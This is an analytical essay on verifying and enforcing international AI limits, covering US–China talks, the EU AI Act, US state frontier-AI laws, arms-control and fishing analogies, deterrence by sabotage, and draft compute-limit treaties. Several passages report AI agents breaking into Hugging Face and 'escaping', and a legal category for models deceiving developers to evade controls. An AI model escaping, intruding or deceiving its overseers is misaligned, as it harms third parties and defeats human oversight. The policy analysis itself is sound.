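After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks this may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits.

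Some Chinese statements are more encouraging. In July, President Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, but they don't commit China to letting anyone into its data centres. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, addresses verification more directly, arguing for independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets.

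China also suspects that safety talks are another way to hold back its technology. A social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster has said so, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Recent US chip controls make that suspicion understandable. A verification system would have to inspect both countries on the same terms, so China would have to be allowed taps in US data centres too.

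Daley describes how distrust can make verification steadily harder. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data. The other side is then less certain that the first state is complying and demands more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Reporting only verdicts on compliance and sharing control of the equipment would slow this cycle, although a series of verdicts could still reveal something, such as how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. These measures can't persuade a country to join if it expects a small lead in AI to become permanent.

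### From two states to hundreds of actors

A method that works between two states becomes unwieldy if every member has to check every other. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means one pair for two members, 45 for ten and 19,900 for 200. No data centre could make room for trusted computers from 200 countries.

Cankaya's three clusters may offer a way around this. A false verdict of compliance can leave the environment only if all three clusters agree on it, so a country that supplied none of them could still rely on a verdict of compliance if it trusted at least one supplier. If the United States, China and a neutral country each supplied a cluster, many governments might trust at least one of them. The three suppliers would have a special role in producing the evidence, but each country could still decide for itself how to respond.

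The more operators there are, the more samples the verifier needs. Suppose one of 500 equally large companies devotes 1 per cent of its work to something forbidden. That is 0.002 per cent of all the companies' work combined, so 300 samples from the common pool would have a 0.6 per cent chance of detecting it. To get the 95 per cent chance from the earlier example, the verifier needs 300 samples from each company, or 150,000 in all. Software could handle that many, especially if each check required little human attention.

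Physical security is harder to scale up. Every evaluation environment handles valuable secrets and needs guards both sides accept. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten sites and 63 per cent with 100. Several data centres could share one environment, but then their secrets would have to leave the building. Small operators would also pay more relative to their size. Cankaya thinks an evaluation environment might be as small as three server racks, which would add very little to a site with 100,000 chips but is roughly as much equipment as a company with 100 chips owns.

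Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers. A tap at a provider's data centre records the traffic of every customer there, so the number of places to monitor depends on the number of large data centres rather than the number of developers. States could reserve the most demanding checks for these sites. Domestic regulators could use cheaper methods, such as trusted execution environments, for smaller companies, because companies under one government have less reason to suspect the chips than rival states do.

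Many countries would need expertise to take part in verification. Rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to report on themselves, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports don't replace outside verification. Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, recommend that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. This joint work would also help with the many data centres outside the two leading countries, where host governments would have to let inspectors in.

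But as training takes less compute, more of the relevant work can move to clusters too small and numerous to tap and guard. In case C, where an individual commits a crime with a downloaded model, tapping the cable would be ordinary surveillance.

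## What happens after a violation is found

Proof that someone broke a rule changes little unless somebody with power over the offender acts on it. Countries that monitor each other often lack that power, but a government usually has it over companies that operate or sell in its territory. The EU and three US states have passed laws that apply this power to AI developers.

### What the laws allow

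The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as an escalating sequence. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it then finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

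A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing to hand over data or give access to a model carries the same maximum, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which is enough to deter a violation worth €100 million if the chance of punishment is at least one third.

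*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which share a template. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
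| Start | Enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
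| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Every year |

A $1 million fine under California's law is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. A fine this small can't deter a profitable violation by itself. But according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law is also meant to help legislators write better rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, the state checks the disclosures, and legislators use the results to improve the rules.

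Letting a company partly write the rule it has to follow weakens this approach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog that believes it has found a violation can do little more than publicise it.

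### An incident that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of the reporting duties. A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the reporting duty probably did not apply. All three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody could say with confidence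 that the break-in met every condition, and establishing whether a model deceived its developer may require the information that a report is supposed to supply.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event that reveals an unexpected dangerous ability or a security failure, whether or not someone got hurt. To limit the burden, they would allow a short notice at first and the details later. New York could make some changes of this kind fairly quickly, because its law lets regulators write detailed rules. California relies on its legislature to update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

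Even when a reporting duty is narrow, the state can act on what it learns by other means. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and the state later sued the company. But other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

### What the European Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August. Most of these requests had little to do with catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other asked the 30-odd companies that had not published summaries of their training data about those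 summaries and about copyright. The Commission can notice a missing summary much more easily than it can check whether a developer has secured an unreleased model.

The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

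The AI Office has a small staff for the task. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that it had about 145 people in summer 2026, around 35 of whom oversaw the most powerful models, and that the work would probably take more than 150. If those 35 divided their time equally among a dozen developers, each developer would get about three of them, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The AI Office was due to gain 38 more staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though they may not all work on frontier models.

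More staff would help only if developers let them see the evidence. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much compute developers used.

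Political pressure may also affect how the Commission uses its powers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against US companies, and a large fine could lead to retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI. The p in the deterrence condition then depends on trade policy as well as on the quality of the evidence.

### Whom the laws reach

None of the four laws sets a training limit like the one the developer in case A exceeds. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations takes on extra duties, and would violate the law by concealing the model or neglecting those duties. In the EU, according to the European Commission's guidance, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could expose a developer that stays silent.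 If governments agreed on a ceiling, legislators would mainly have to add it to these laws, which already provide an institution, a reporting procedure and a scale of fines.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the three states' threshold. A single larger model makes its developer a "frontier developer", but the developer must publish a report before release only for models above the threshold.

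California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises only large frontier developers, so the hidden group in case B would escape its fines even if investigators found it, unless the group's revenue exceeded $500 million. The EU's rules have no revenue test and cover foreign developers, but they depend on the model reaching the EU market, and a group that keeps its model to itself has no sales there to lose. Governments would have to rely on other laws, such as those on smuggling or fraud, or create a new offence of undeclared training.

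The AI laws regulate developers, so the police would pursue the individual offender in case C under ordinary criminal law. The EU can act earlier, against the developer. An open licence does not exempt a model from the rules on systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the Commission's first requests also went to Chinese companies. The Commission could fine a developer for releasing dangerous weights without proper tests, but an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

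Regulators can also reach many small offenders through the companies that distribute their products. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A few app stores and search engines are much easier to supervise than thousands of app makers. Supervising them can make illegal apps harder to find, but it doesn't affect someone who already runs a model at home.

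### Methane alerts that few people answered

Software already monitors many actors across borders in fields other than AI, even though nobody can punish most of them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs one such system for methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Its Methane Alert and Response System searches satellite images for large plumes. Machine-learning models pick out likely leaks, and analysts check them. UNEP then notifies the government and, if it can identify one, the company.

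These alerts can lead to quick repairs. In Nigeria, a leak had continued for about six months when UNEP reported it, and the operator replaced the faulty equipment within two weeks. But most alerts went unanswered. UNEP's 2024 edition of *An Eye on Methane* found that governments and companies had responded to 1 per cent of roughly 1,200 alerts over two years. By the 2025 edition, the share had risen to 12 per cent.

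A government may also answer an alert without fixing the leak. If satellites detect 90 per cent of large leaks and recipients answer 12 per cent of the alerts, about 11 per cent of large leaks lead to an answer. Perfect detection would raise this only to 12 per cent, whereas doubling the response rate would raise it to about 22 per cent.

UNEP has no power to fine anyone, and a recipient who ignores an alert usually loses only some reputation. Fixing a leak can save money, since the operator can sell the gas. A developer asked to abandon a profitable training run has a much stronger reason not to answer. The rise from 1 to 12 per cent suggests that persistent contact helps, but it happened where compliance is relatively cheap.

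### Fishing vessels under satellite surveillance

Fishing gives a better idea of what consequences add to monitoring, because some coastal states punish violators and others do not. Large ships can broadcast their identity and position by radio. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared these broadcasts with vessels that AI models had found in satellite images from 2017 to 2021. About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. They were not necessarily fishing illegally, since many countries don't require small industrial vessels to broadcast publicly, and some track them through private systems. But without the images, outsiders would have known little about most of the fleet.

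Two 2025 studies in *Science* seem to disagree about how well marine protected areas work. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues found an average of about one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in reserves that ban industrial fishing, nine times fewer than in unprotected coastal waters. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues detected industrial vessels in 47 per cent of the protected areas they studied, and two thirds of those vessels were missing from public tracking.

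The difference is largely in the rules, because Seguin and colleagues included many areas where protection is weak and industrial fishing may be legal. Clear bans therefore seem to go with high compliance, but the comparison can't prove that the bans caused the compliance, since governments may have placed some strict reserves where few vessels wanted to fish.

Indonesia provides stronger evidence, because its enforcement changed abruptly. From late 2014 the government barred foreign-built vessels from fishing, restricted transfers of fish at sea, and seized and sank hundreds of boats that fished illegally. *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data to estimate that foreign fishing fell by more than 90 per cent and total fishing by at least 25 per cent. The threat of losing a ship is a likelier cause of this decline than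 satellite monitoring.

Importing countries can use access to their markets to penalise violations where a navy can't. The EU issues a "yellow card" to countries that fail to control illegal fishing, and can follow this warning with a ban on their seafood. Thailand, a major exporter, received a yellow card in 2015. It rewrote its fisheries laws and strengthened its monitoring of vessels, and the Commission lifted the warning in 2019. The threat of a ban gave the Thai government a reason to inspect Thai boats, so the EU did not need to inspect every one itself.

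The enforcement of fishing rules comes close to being distributed. Scientists and non-profits publish what satellites show, coastal states arrest ships, and importing states refuse fish. But a fishing crew has to bring its heavy, perishable catch to a port, where officials can wait for it. A group that has trained an AI model can use it where it is or send copies abroad as files, so only the hardware gives officials a comparable chance to intervene.

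### Who inspects under arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties bind states that have no police force above them. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements by who inspects, using a database at Uppsala University.

| | The parties themselves | A body the treaty created | An existing outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) | 53% | 26% | 21% |

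In 58 of 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, the parties did the work themselves. Two rivals can check each other without help, but checking in pairs is unwieldy in a large group, and small states may lack the expertise.

Outside bodies ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms in the data, but they carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which members can demand when they suspect a violation. Thirteen cases are few, but the pattern makes sense because a state accused by its rival will dispute the rival's findings, and other states may find a third party easier to believe. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements for AI and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

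Adding parties seems to weaken verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties START I, New START and INF scored between 54 and 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no agreed system of inspection, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to symmetry, since both sides wanted strong checks and could insist on them. The scores depend partly on the weights they chose, but the Biological Weapons Convention lacks an agreed inspection system whatever the weights.

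The INF treaty banned a whole class of missiles and had strong verification, but this did not settle what to do about a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Neither side could impose a penalty through the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

The nuclear deal with Iran failed in the opposite way. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Punishing compliant members weakens deterrence, so an AI agreement would need to protect them from sanctions as well as expose violators.

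The newest US–Chinese understanding on AI leaves both problems for later. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government has published a means of checking this. The rule would be hard to verify even with goodwill, because an outsider observing an attack can't see whether an officer weighed the decision or merely approved what a machine proposed. For now each side has to trust the other to comply, though the understanding may still influence how each military trains its officers and designs its systems.

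### Withholding markets and chips

A state that finds a violation can still refuse to trade with the violator. For AI, the most valuable things to withhold are probably access to a large market and to advanced chips. The EU can already exclude a model from its market, and the United States and its allies control much of the chip supply.

A trade sanction influences behaviour only if it depends on that behaviour. Thailand knew what it had to change to keep selling fish to Europe. US chip controls restrict China because it is a rival, and the United States would not currently lift them in return for any promise about AI safety. China therefore can't gain chips by complying with a safety agreement, or lose many by breaking one. The United States could give China a reason to comply by offering some chips in return for verified limits, but it would be giving up part of its lead.

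The threat also weakens as the target finds alternatives. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, while they built up domestic production. He thought China was many years behind in making its own. If he is right, chip access will be a strong incentive for some time. If China catches up sooner, S will shrink as the country needs fewer foreign chips.

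Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Chipmakers lose sales, and European companies could lose a model they depend on. Each country would prefer the others to bear these losses, and a violator could exploit this by offering contracts to any country that refuses to join the sanctions. Governments can make the threat of sanctions more credible by agreeing in advance which violation leads to which sanction. If they decide only after a violation, the violator has time to lobby them one by one.

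### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Trade sanctions may be too slow if a state expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more forceful deterrent. They argue that no major power would tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because it could let the rival dominate everyone else. Each state could threaten to disable such a project, which would leave its rivals little reason to start one.

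They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The response could escalate from spying to covert sabotage and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They think the major powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want the powers to state clearly what would provoke a response and to build large data centres away from cities. The scheme needs no central authority because each power acts on its own judgement.

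It differs from a fine, because sabotage mainly takes away the prize. Suppose a project costs C, would be worth G if it succeeded, and fails with probability p because rivals disable it. The project is not worth starting when

(1 − p) × G ≤ C, or p ≥ 1 − C / G

If success in a project would be worth ten times its cost, rivals need a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, and a 99 per cent chance if success would be worth 100 times the cost. A state that believes superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance might therefore go ahead even with a very small chance of success.

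Repeated attempts would improve the rivals' chances. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, seven attempts would stop it about 99 per cent of the time. But if each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, seven attempts would carry about a 13 per cent risk of war. The target would also learn from each failure, so later attempts might do worse than the calculation assumes.

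Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that spies and satellites can follow chips, buildings and electricity but may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that a frontier project involves too many people and too much equipment to stay hidden from determined intelligence services. It adds that states don't have to identify the exact moment a model becomes superintelligent, because they could respond earlier, when a rival is about to hand AI research over to AI systems entirely. This reply is convincing for projects that need enormous data centres, but it gets weaker as training takes less compute. States would also have to agree on what counts as full automation, which may be hard because leading developers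 already use AI for a growing share of their research.

The danger of escalation is harder to answer. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, 2025) argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear weapons deter an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM calls for striking first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A nuclear-armed state might treat this as an act of war. Defenders of the scheme reply that covert sabotage is less provocative than an open attack, and that a race without any deterrent might be more dangerous still. But a developer that can't tell covert sabotage from an ordinary fault may repair the damage and continue, without learning that it crossed a line.

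Mistakes would also do much more harm than in a system of fines, because an attack, unlike a fine, cannot be reversed on appeal. If intelligence agencies watched 20 large AI projects and had a 1 per cent chance each year of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 18 per cent a year and 87 per cent over ten years. Joint inspections of the kind Cankaya proposes could prevent some of these mistakes by showing that a suspicious project is harmless. Governments would have to arrange the inspections before a crisis, since a state is unlikely to open its data centres to a country that it fears will attack it.

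MAIM applies mainly to case A, where the project is large and everyone knows where it is. In case B, rivals would have to find the data centres before they could threaten them. In case C, the threat is useless because thousands of copies of the model already exist and the offender is one person among millions.

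## Proposals for central limits on AI development

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to judge for itself when the project has gone too far. A treaty could set the limit in advance and provide for inspections to check compliance. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. They want to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to prevent this, which may take decades.

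### How the strictest proposal works

The treaty's rules depend on the size of a training run.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about a million dollars. Training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. They chose such a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because improving algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same number of operations. The treaty's technical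 body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these, many with published weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them. In case C, where an individual commits a crime with a downloaded model, the treaty would therefore only keep the offender from getting a much better model later.

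Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to find, register and start monitoring these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction.

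Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips to make a banned training run impractical on unregistered hardware. Sixteen H100s running at half their full speed in a fast, low-precision number format would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days, so somebody with an open-weight model and 16 unregistered chips could break that rule without giving inspectors a routine reason to visit. A lower chip limit would close this gap, but Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

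### Who inspects and who decides

Before a training run between the two limits, the developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the computation needed. Two on-site inspectors, one from the United States and one from China, would then each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, since a new method could be a sign of forbidden research. Under this treaty, a known developer exceeding a training limit, as in case A, would have to do so while foreign inspectors were on site.

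Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change a threshold for up to 30 days. The Executive Council would appoint the director-general and make the main decisions. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto anything the Technical Body decided. The Council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries.

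Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Council would first have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the treaty as drafted would let the United States block an inspection of a US site and China block one of a Chinese site. Its procedures would therefore give the most protection to the two countries most capable of breaking it. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence service to watch the other, although both would receive everything the technical body collected.

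### What follows a breach

A country that suspected a violation would first ask the other government about it. That government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. This decision would also have to be unanimous, so the Council could hardly punish one of its own members.

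If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, the treaty would let any member take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, that member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to announce publicly which activities it was targeting and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

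At this last stage, a treaty with a strong centre relies on individual states to decide for themselves whether to attack, much as mutual assured AI malfunction does. The public rules should make such attacks more predictable. But the treaty presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a company that miscounted its operations and reached 1.1 × 10²⁴. An attack on the company would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was.

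### Proposals with higher limits

Three other proposals set limits on computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made up of chip tracking, export controls and limits built into hardware. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years and using that time to build a lasting system of international oversight. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre is most concerned about AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the proposed limits, shown here with processing speeds converted into H100-equivalents.

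| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training needs a licence or monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | Not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | No limit at monitored sites | Not specified | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Clusters need a licence or monitoring above | 16 H100s | Not specified | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
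| Main institutions | US–Chinese council, technical body | Expert panel that revises the limits | Licensing authority, later international oversight | Licensing authority that approves training |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about four years. A ban at 10²⁷ would cost the industry much less now, but within a few years it would allow models as capable as those it stops today. Only Scher and colleagues require owners to gather their chips at monitored sites. The others rely more on licences, which leave owners freer but make it harder to check what each cluster is doing.

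Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limits as algorithms improve. The panel could give new models a broad set of tests and look for any that performed as well as an older model but used less computation. If a new model needed only a fifth as many operations, for example, a limit of 10²⁵ would fall to 2 × 10²⁴. This would keep the limit up to date when progress is gradual. But the panel could react to a sudden improvement only after a developer had made it, and only if that developer let the panel test the model.

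Another weakness of such limits is that a small training run can benefit from the computation behind a much larger model. *Keep the Future Human* therefore also counts the computation used to prepare the training data. If another AI model wrote that data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. A run of 10²³ operations on data from a model that took 10²⁶ to train would count as slightly more than 10²⁶. This is a fairer measure of the computation the new model benefits from, but inspectors would need a reliable history of the data, which no meter on a chip can provide.

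### A single developer for the whole world

Countries could also let only one international organisation develop the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this an international monopoly and note that many scholars and policymakers favoured one for nuclear technology in the 1940s. They claim that it would require less invasive monitoring than limits on every country's development, but might reduce national sovereignty.

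The claim is plausible for training. When many companies are allowed to train models up to a limit, inspectors have to find out how much computation each has used and for what. When only one organisation is allowed to train large models, any large training run elsewhere is a violation, whatever the model is for. But other companies would still need big data centres to run models for their customers, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody trained new models there. The monitoring would become much lighter only if the organisation ran those services as well, which would give it control of an important part of the world economy.

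A monopoly also gives countries more reason to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. A country that secretly broke an AI monopoly would be in the first country's position. Powerful countries also worry that a rival might capture the organisation from within. They more readily accept an arrangement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a few countries keep the technology and the rest promise not to develop it in return for some of its benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which approach is most feasible for AI.

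A multi-sovereign design is meant to reduce the danger of capture by giving every member the means to monitor and halt development. An international organisation would run most of the world's frontier compute at a few sites, and all members could see how it used that compute. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the sites off. As a last resort, a member with the military means could destroy a site, so the organisation would build the sites far from cities.

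The 30 per cent threshold for a halt is a compromise. A single-member veto would invite blackmail, while a majority requirement could let a large bloc protect a dangerous project. But governments often vote together, and in an organisation with 100 members, the 27 countries of the European Union would need only three allies to stop all frontier development. The shared switch would also have to work after a host country had seized the site. That requires secure controls inside the chips, and nobody has yet built such controls.

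### Why limits on chips lead to limits on research

All these designs have trouble with falling compute needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is slower than the sixfold estimate. To give the same protection after t years, their limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to

16 / 3^t

At threefold a year, the reduction reaches a single chip after about two and a half years, and at sixfold a year, after about a year and a half. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* plans for, even the slower rate adds up to a 3.5-billion-fold reduction. Long before then, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

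Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would let two chips do work that used to take 14, and the inspectors might not hear of it until somebody had used it.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, and advances in AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. For banned topics, members would have to prevent teaching, publishing and funding as well as experiments. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable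 in general. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include these restrictions because they see no other way to make the limits last.

Some supporters of central limits take some encouragement from the small number of researchers involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview these people and keep track of where they work. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

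*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether governments could enforce such a ban. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to register a cluster that small. But promising ideas often fail at a larger scale, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which ones work.

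Scher lists 28 measures that could help. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective against secret projects. At known companies, software could review code and flag signs of forbidden research without showing the code to a human inspector. Inspectors could also look for new methods in any training on monitored chips, which would make it hard for a group to use a secret discovery at the largest data centres. Some measures could start soon, but others, especially those for checking how chips are used, still need a lot of development.

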